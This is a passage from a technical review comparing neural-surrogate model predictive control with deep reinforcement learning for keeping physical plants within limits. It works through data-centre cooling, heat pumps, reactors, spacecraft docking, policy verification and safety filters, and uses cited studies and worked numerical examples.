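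The twin's reported accuracy is not enough to judge how serious this is, because Zhang and colleagues give no error figures for the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, which are the quantities the limits apply to. That air must stay between 18 and 27 °C, with a relative humidity of 30 to 60 per cent. The reported average errors, between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent, are for other quantities, such as the returning air and water temperatures, the cooling load and the electricity use.

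They report savings of up to 4.09 per cent with no violations in the twin, which they had calibrated to a real data centre. They do not report how the policies performed in the plant itself, and they say the framework still needs wider testing in real data centres.

### Recorded data from the Frontier supercomputer

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, use a gradient-based solver with explicit temperature limits, but only on past records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Frontier has three active water loops. In 2023 its pumps ran at about 200 kilograms of water per second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer, regardless of how much cooling the computers needed. For each of 47,186 ten-minute records, Jadhav and Liu calculated the water flow and supply temperature that would have used the least electricity.

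Their model is a set of physical equations instead of a neural network. In each loop, the temperature of the returning water is

$$T_{\text{return}}=T_{\text{supply}}+\frac{Q}{f\,m\,c},$$

where $Q$ is the heat from the computers, $m$ the total flow, $f$ the loop's share of it and $c$ the specific heat of the coolant. The equipment limit is 45 °C, and the solver had to keep every loop below 42 °C. The right-hand side is a convex function of flow and supply temperature, so the permitted settings form a convex set. Each problem took less than 10 milliseconds to solve, but this is a much easier task than planning through a neural network.

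Without limits on how fast the settings could change, the calculated savings were 30.1 per cent of the energy used by pumps and cooling-tower fans. Jadhav and Liu then limited each change to 50 kilograms per second and 1 °C per ten-minute step, to protect the pipes and heat exchangers. The savings fell only to 27.8 per cent. With a less favourable assumption about how pump power depends on flow, they were 21.3 per cent.

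The limits on change also led to nine violations of the 42 °C limit, up from none, with a maximum of 42.9 °C. All nine occurred with the pumps at full capacity, and Jadhav and Liu attribute them to the capacity of the system. But the unrestricted solver met the limit on the same records by choosing a different supply temperature. For example, if the supply water is at 33 °C when the heat in the busiest loop jumps to 8 megawatts, the water would return at 43.9 °C even at full flow. Lowering the supply temperature by the permitted 1 °C would only reduce that to 42.9 °C. A controller that predicted the jump could have started cooling the supply water one step earlier. Jadhav and Liu solve each step without looking ahead, and suggest MPC with several steps as an improvement.

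The study can't show how often the real plant would have broken its limits, because the same equations choose the settings and predict their results. The comparison of the model with the plant's records is also a weaker test than it looks. Jadhav and Liu point out that the data set calculates $Q$ from the measured flow and temperature rise, using a specific heat of 3,709 joules per kilogram per degree. Their model converts $Q$ back into a temperature rise using 3,500, so it predicts a rise about 6 per cent above the recorded one almost regardless of how the plant behaves. The resulting error of up to 0.9 °C mostly reflects the difference between the two constants, although they call the comparison a genuine test. It provides little evidence of the model's accuracy at the lower flows that the solver prefers.

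### More time to compute, but less data

Cooling plants react slowly because water, air and equipment store heat. If a loop contains 50 tonnes of water and the servers add 1,000 kilowatts of heat, the water warms by only 0.29 °C per minute even without cooling, so a controller can take a minute to choose its next action. The 41-millisecond solver that was about 330 times too slow for the laser would use about 0.01 per cent of a five-minute interval.

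A slow plant also limits how far a model error can move the water temperature from its predicted value between two measurements. If the surrogate overestimates the cooling by 100 kilowatts, the water in this loop ends up 0.14 °C warmer than predicted after five minutes, and the next plan starts from the measured temperature. But that plan still overestimates the cooling by 100 kilowatts, and the temperature error keeps growing if the controller can't quickly reverse a decision. If a chiller has to stay off for two hours after it is switched off, the water could end up 3.4 °C warmer than predicted.

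Slow plants also produce little data for correcting the model. Luo and colleagues took one measurement every five minutes, which gave them around 300 examples per day and about 10,000 per month. A drone that makes 50 decisions per second collects 10,000 examples in 200 seconds. Meanwhile, the plant changes as dirt builds up in heat exchangers, maintenance removes it and sensors drift. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day for this reason, and Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new data and retraining every few months.

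### Enforcing limits outside the optimiser

A plant can have several layers of protection that don't depend on the learned model. In the two buildings with Trane, the learned controller mostly chose targets for equipment that had its own controls. It could request water at any temperature between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 to 11.1 °C) from a chiller, which then adjusted itself to reach that temperature. The building management system checked each request first and could change it. A bad prediction could therefore lead to a poor target, but not to an arbitrary command. In the Chinese data centre, the policy set fan speeds and valve positions directly, which removed the local temperature control of those units.

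Alarms and interlocks provide further protection. An alarm alerts staff when a measurement passes a threshold, while an interlock acts automatically, for example by stopping a compressor before the water in a chiller freezes. An interlock that protects the equipment does not necessarily protect the servers, since stopping a chiller warms the server room. When a data centre is at risk of exceeding a temperature limit, the safe response is usually more cooling, which requires spare equipment.

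These layers work best when they do not share sensors or software with the optimiser. In one of the Trane buildings, the sensors in the chillers read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, and the 45 °F limit applied to the shared sensor. The learned controller compensated by setting the chillers to 47 °F. Luo and colleagues treat this as a useful correction for badly calibrated sensors. But if the shared sensor was wrong, the water was 2 °F over the limit, and any check that relied on that sensor would have missed it.

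The automatic fallbacks described by Gamble and Gao and by Luo and colleagues respond after a limit has been violated, so they can shorten a violation but not prevent it. To prevent one, the switch has to act earlier. In the 50-tonne loop, if the cooling fails and backup chillers need ten minutes to take effect, they must start while the water is still about 3 °C below its limit.

The fallback controller also has to be able to keep the limits. The proofs described earlier rely on a trusted rule that always keeps the plant within a safe set. Engineers tuned the existing rules while preparing the buildings for the Trane trial, but those rules still broke some of the limits, and Luo and colleagues don't prove when the rules could keep the rest. When the learned controller found no acceptable action and the existing rules took over, there was no guarantee that they would do better in that state.

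## Comparisons with deep reinforcement learning: violations and opacity

Cao and colleagues expect MPC with a neural surrogate to be more transparent than a DRL policy, which they call a black box. Transparency could mean that an operator can read the limit in the controller, understand why it took a particular action, or have proof that it will keep the limit. The limit is clearly easier to read in MPC. MPC has a smaller advantage in explaining actions, and it is often harder to verify in advance than a DRL policy.

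### Reading the limit

In an MPC controller, the limit is an explicit constraint in the optimisation problem. An engineer can check whether it is hard or soft and change its value before the next interval. But the constraint applies to predictions, so the engineer can tell from it what the controller is aiming for, but not how closely the plant will stay within the limit.

A policy's weights contain no line that states the limit. Zhan and colleagues put their data centre's 25 °C limit only in the training reward, so changing it would require retraining. Other policies take the limit as an input. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, train heat-pump policies that receive the distance between the room temperature and each comfort bound. They vary the bounds during training, so an operator can later change a bound within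 the trained range without retraining. Even then, an operator cannot tell from the input whether the policy respects the limit.

### Explaining an action

With each action, an MPC controller also produces predicted temperatures and a shadow price for every limit the plan reaches. In the fan example, an engineer can explain a speed of 0.7 by showing that a slightly slower fan would put the predicted temperature over the limit. The engineer can also adjust the limit, solve again and see how the plan changes.

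This explanation depends on an opaque network, so the engineer can't tell from the weights whether the hump at middling speeds comes from hot exhaust air or from sparse training data. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, that physical models help engineers understand the plant's behaviour, but a neural model can lose this advantage.

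The action can also depend on factors unrelated to the plant, such as the solver's starting plan and when it stops. When the predicted excess with the fan off is 2 °C, the solver may return a speed of 0.2 or 0.633 from different starting plans, and stopping early can produce another speed. To reproduce an action, an engineer needs the measurements, the version of the network, the starting plan and the number of iterations. If the solver stops at a time limit, a rerun on a busier computer may give a different answer. Liebeskind and colleagues' MPC results vary slightly between runs for this reason.

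A policy with no memory and no random element always gives the same action for the same input, but its output includes no reason for that action. Engineers can measure how the action changes with each input or simulate its consequences, but neither method explains why the policy selects that action over another.

### How a policy learns a limit

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward. If $\ell_k$ is the energy cost at step $k$ and $c_k$ the number of degrees outside the limits, the reward is

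$$r_k=-\ell_k-w\,c_k.$$

This is a soft constraint with weight $w$, and it fails if the weight is too low, as in MPC. The MPC solver applies the weight to each new plan, whereas a policy learns from it during training and keeps the resulting behaviour afterwards.

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight automatically. The designer sets a budget $d$ for the expected total violation, and training alternates between improving the policy and updating a multiplier $\lambda$, which takes the place of $w$:

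$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d))\big).$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the estimated total violation, with later steps counting for less, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

The budget applies to an average over many runs, not to each step. If later steps are not discounted, a budget of one degree-hour per day allows a room to be 0.1 °C too warm for ten hours every day, or 5 °C too warm for two hours once every ten days. Servers might tolerate the small daily excess but shut down during the large one.

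A budget of zero would rule out both, but training may be unable to meet it. Liebeskind and colleagues set $d=0$ in a simulation where the room could start outside its bounds. Some violation was then unavoidable, so the multiplier could only rise, and it reached its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The intended hard constraint therefore became a penalty, and the researchers' choice of cap set its final weight.

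### One heat pump, several controllers

Liebeskind and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of hard or soft limits. They simulated one 192-square-metre house in Brussels with a heat pump, underfloor heating and no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller set the heat pump's output to keep the room temperature within a comfort band, which was narrower when the family was at home.

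They compared MPC with two standard DRL algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Each had a hard version and a soft version with twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2. The hard DRL versions used the Lagrangian method, and hard MPC used a penalty weight of 1,000. The researchers trained every DRL version five times with different random seeds. The table gives averages over three 14-day tests, with violations in degree-hours.

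| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (°C h) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedback controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

At a weight of 2, the largest of the twelve, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most about 2 per cent. Switching from the soft to the hard formulation raised energy use by 7 per cent for MPC, 30 per cent for DDPG and 33 per cent for SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does.

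The choice of algorithm had a larger effect on limit violations. At a weight of 2, the policies used about as much energy as MPC but had twice the violations. Their results also varied with the random seed. SAC averaged 13.1 degree-hours with a standard deviation of 5.9, so an operator who installs one trained policy may get a much better or worse one than the average. All these violations are small when spread over 14 days. The SAC average is equivalent to a mean excess of 0.04 °C, although a mean can hide a few large excursions.

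The figures of 30 and 33 per cent depend on the multiplier's cap, and a lower cap would probably have reduced them. For the Lagrangian policies, Liebeskind and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest energy use, provided that violations were no worse than the simple controller's. This tuning did not favour stricter compliance, which may be one reason why SAC with a fixed weight of 100 had half the violations of its Lagrangian version.

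That fixed-weight SAC policy also broke the limits slightly less than hard MPC did, so a policy trained with penalties can match MPC on compliance, though this one used 35 per cent more energy. The result suggests that some of MPC's violations were avoidable, and an inaccurate model is their most likely cause.

Every algorithm needed much more energy per degree-hour to eliminate the last few violations. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour took at most about 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Moving from a weight of 2 to the hard version took about 13 kWh per degree-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG.

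MPC had more information than the policies during operation. It received exact forecasts of the weather and of the heat from people and appliances for the next 24 hours, and estimated the temperatures of the walls and floor from past measurements. The policies had no memory, no forecast of heat from people and appliances, and weather forecasts for only five points in time, up to 12 hours ahead. However, each policy was trained for 1.2 million steps, equivalent to 34 years of operation, while two weeks of data were enough to fit the MPC model. Few operators could train a policy for that long without an accurate simulator.

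The MPC controller used a simple physical model with five temperatures, not a neural surrogate. It solved a mixed-integer linear program, with binary variables for whether the fan and pump were running. Its solver could usually find a plan within 1 per cent of the best one, so the study does not show how MPC would compare if a local solver had to optimise through a neural network.

### A benchmark that knows the future

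In *PC-Gym*, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) compare DRL with nonlinear MPC on simulated chemical plants. In one test, the controller adjusts a reactor's cooling water to reach a target concentration while keeping the reactor between 321 and 327 K. They trained one DDPG policy with a penalty for leaving this range and one without. The reported violation probabilities were 0.0003 with the penalty, 0.0727 without it and zero for MPC.

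The paper defines these numbers as shares of runs, but they seem to be shares of time steps. The smallest nonzero share of 50 runs is 0.02, yet the number for the penalised policy is 0.0003. Over 50 runs of 60 steps, the numbers match 218 and 1 out of 3,000 steps. If so, the penalised policy broke a limit in one of the 50 runs, or 2 per cent.

MPC used the simulator itself as its model and knew the exact state and all future disturbances within its horizon, which no real controller could do. Bloor and colleagues call it an oracle and use it as an upper bound on performance. The comparison is unfair to DRL, and it is also weak evidence for MPC with a surrogate, because a controller whose model is the plant can't suffer from model error. MPC's zero violations do suggest that IPOPT found feasible plans for this small reactor.

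Bloor and colleagues also tested SAC and DDPG policies outside their training range. The temperature of the reactor's incoming liquid varied between 330 and 370 K in training and was raised to 375 K in the test. SAC had handled the training disturbances better, but at 375 K it overreacted and caused a large spike in the reactor's temperature. DDPG, which had learned gentler control, did better. The laser surrogate's failure at the sharp corner had a similar cause, since its training had not covered that situation either.

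In the wider literature, too, the method with the better model usually performs better. According to Reiter and colleagues, MPC outperformed DRL in most comparisons with a known model, by less than 4 per cent in two studies and by 16 per cent in another. DRL did better in some studies with poor models, but the MPC controllers in those studies made no allowance for model error.

### Docking against a controller that ignores the limits

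*Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026) reports a comparison that favours DRL on violations. A small spacecraft must dock with another while respecting seventeen limits, including a cone-shaped approach corridor and a maximum closing speed that depends on distance. During training, a violation could end the run early, and larger violations were more likely to do so. When a run ended early, the policy lost the reward it could have earned in the rest of it.

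The comparison controller was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which applies a fixed linear rule to the difference between the spacecraft's state and a reference path. The policy's overall violation rate was a third of the LQR's. But the policy captured the target in 78.7 per cent of runs, with a spread of 21.1 percentage points, while the LQR captured it every time.

An LQR has no constraints, and its quadratic cost cannot express the limits that Arora and colleagues say it broke on 33.1 per cent of steps. The policy had trained on those limits, so the comparison shows the benefit of including limits at all, but not whether DRL includes them better than MPC would. The policy's lower capture rate also makes its lower violation rate harder to interpret, because a spacecraft that never completes its approach may avoid some of the hardest manoeuvres.

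An overall violation rate can also hide large differences between limits. *SCoCaT* (2026), another docking study, reports that stricter training cut violations of the fuel limit from 63 to 3 per cent, but violations of the line-of-sight limit stayed above 84 per cent, which the paper attributes to the geometry of the task. The stricter training made penalties more severe only for fuel, docking speed and rotation rate, so the experiment can't show whether a stricter line-of-sight penalty would have helped.

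*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) reports much lower violation rates for a spacecraft that captures a tumbling object with a robot arm. In 1,000 simulated trials, the policy never broke the limit that prevents collisions with the spacecraft's base, and it exceeded the contact force limit in 0.27 per cent of steps. If the trials were independent, this gives 95 per cent confidence that collisions occur in fewer than about one trial in 330.

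### A predictable run time

Reiter and colleagues write that engineers can usually put a tight bound on a policy network's run time, whereas the solve time of nonlinear MPC often has no bound.

In the heat-pump study, a policy took 0.022 milliseconds per step on average and 0.126 at most. Hard MPC took 4.3 seconds on average and 6.3 at most, because the researchers limited each solve to two seconds and the controller could solve up to three times per step. Both were easily fast enough for a 15-minute interval. The laser described earlier has an interval of 0.125 milliseconds, which would be far too short for hard MPC at these speeds. A policy of this size would meet that deadline on average, but the slowest DDPG step would miss it by 0.001 milliseconds.

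### Verifying a policy before use

A policy stays the same after training, so engineers can try to prove that it will keep the plant within its limits from every starting state in a given set. Open-loop verification examines the network alone and might show that it always sets cooling to full above a certain temperature. Proving that the plant stays within a temperature limit requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the plant and the policy together over many steps.

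Most closed-loop methods calculate a range that contains every state the plant could reach, then use that range to calculate the next one. These ranges can grow far too wide. Suppose that water starts between 22 and 23 °C, heat adds 0.8 °C per step, and the policy removes $0.5+0.5(T-22)$ °C, where $T$ is the water temperature. The true range after one step is 22.3 to 22.8 °C, because the policy cools warmer water more. If the software treats temperature and cooling as unrelated, it combines the warmest water with the weakest cooling and the coolest water with the strongest, and gets 21.8 to 23.3 °C. After three steps, the upper end of its range is 24.3 °C. The method then can't prove that the water stays within a 24 °C limit, although the water never gets warmer than 23 °C.

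Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this problem by tracking how the policy and the plant depend on each other across steps. Where the result is still too loose, their algorithm splits the problem into smaller cases by dividing the range of states or by fixing whether a unit in the network is on or off. It checks many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but say that existing solvers can't yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of practical autonomous systems.

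Verifiers that examine a network on its own can now handle networks far larger than the 300-unit ones of Katz and colleagues. The heat-pump policies have 512 hidden units, and the docking policy has 75,273 parameters. Neither is large by machine-learning standards, but a closed-loop proof has to account for the network again at every step. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) names scalability as a current obstacle, along with the narrow range of properties that engineers can state and the difficulty of modelling a policy's environment correctly.

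Engineers can also choose a policy that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses policies that divide the possible states into boxes and assign one action to each box, so the verifier doesn't need to calculate a range of network outputs. If the states the verifier calculates never touch the unsafe region, the policy is safe according to the model. If all the states calculated for one step lie within those for the previous step, the proof holds indefinitely.

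A failed proof does not show that the policy is unsafe, since the calculated ranges may be too wide. Kresse and colleagues try to repair such policies. Their algorithm works backwards from the possible violation to a step at which a different action would have avoided it. For example, a car about to hit an obstacle may have needed to brake several steps earlier. The algorithm changes the action only in the boxes concerned and then verifies the policy again. It repaired policies in three simulated tasks (cruise control, docking in two dimensions and driving a car), but it can also end without an answer.

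These proofs also need a model of the plant. If that model is a neural surrogate, the verifier has to analyse two networks instead of one, and the assumed disturbances must again be large enough to cover the surrogate's errors.

MPC with a neural surrogate is harder to verify in advance than a deep reinforcement learning policy, because a solver computes its action, which may depend on the previous plan and on when the solver stops. The method of Sambharya and colleagues needs a known formula for the plant. Hose and colleagues check each plan just before use, which is much easier than verifying every possible state, but the operator learns only at run time whether the next plan passes.

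### Filters that correct an action

A safety filter can add an explicit limit to a policy. It leaves a safe action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\min_{a_s}\ \|a-a_s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_s\in\mathcal A_s,$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $\mathcal A_s$ the set of safe actions. The operator can read the limit again, and can see from the log whenever the filter changed an action.

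This is a small convex problem if the safe actions form a convex set. Walter and colleagues make the set convex by approximating the next state as a linear function of the action, plus a set that covers disturbances and approximation errors. Suppose the next temperature is $24.5-2a$ °C, give or take 0.2 °C, and the limit is 24 °C. An action is safe if $24.7-2a\le 24$, so $a$ must be at least 0.35. If the policy proposes 0.2, the filter raises it to 0.35.

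The filter inherits any error in this model. If a unit of action actually cools the water by only 1.5 °C, an action of 0.35 leaves it at 23.98 °C before disturbances and at up to 24.18 °C with them. The plant can then break the limit even though the filter calculated correctly.

If a neural surrogate predicts the next temperature, the filter's optimisation problem is generally non-convex, and a local solver can get stuck, as in the fan example. But the filter usually has fewer actions to choose than MPC.

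A filter that checks only the next temperature can also act too late, like the one-step controller in the earlier cooling loop. Walter and colleagues therefore require the next state to stay in a set from which the limits can still be met at every later step. Such a set is hard to calculate for a complex plant, and it too depends on the model.

They also use the filter during training. A policy trained without it may come to rely on actions that the filter later forbids. In their pendulum test, training with the nearest-action filter took 4.5 to 5.1 times as much computing time as training without it. Training can still fail with the filter. For a simulated household with a battery and a heat pump, three of ten runs with PPO, a common DRL algorithm, failed to converge with the filter, compared with two of ten without it.

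### Training with barrier functions

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a filter so simple that it needs no solver. It relies on a control barrier function $h$, such as the distance between a robot and an obstacle. Like the constraint of Olucak and colleagues, the filter limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. For a velocity $v$, it requires

$$\nabla h\cdot v\ge-\alpha h.$$

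Because there is only one linear constraint, a formula gives the nearest safe velocity. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second and the policy proposes moving at 0.8 metres per second towards an obstacle one metre away, the filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

Yang and colleagues wanted policies that would stay safe without the filter. During training, they corrected unsafe actions and penalised the policy for proposing them. They tested several versions in 1,000 random simulated environments, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

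| Training method | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with no protection. The filter had corrected the policy's mistakes during training, so the policy had never learned to avoid them. If such a filter fails or is switched off, the operator can't assume that the policy has learned to keep within the limits. The penalty accounted for most of the success in runs without a filter, and adding the filter to training raised it by less than one percentage point.

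In this test the filter had an exact model, because the robot moved at precisely the chosen velocity. Yang and colleagues also trained a walking humanoid robot, using a simplified model of its motion for the filter. The real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter at run time, because noisy position estimates make the filter hard to use on real hardware. The robot's safety therefore depended entirely on what the policy had learned, and the policy without a filter had failed in 7.3 per cent of the simulated environments.
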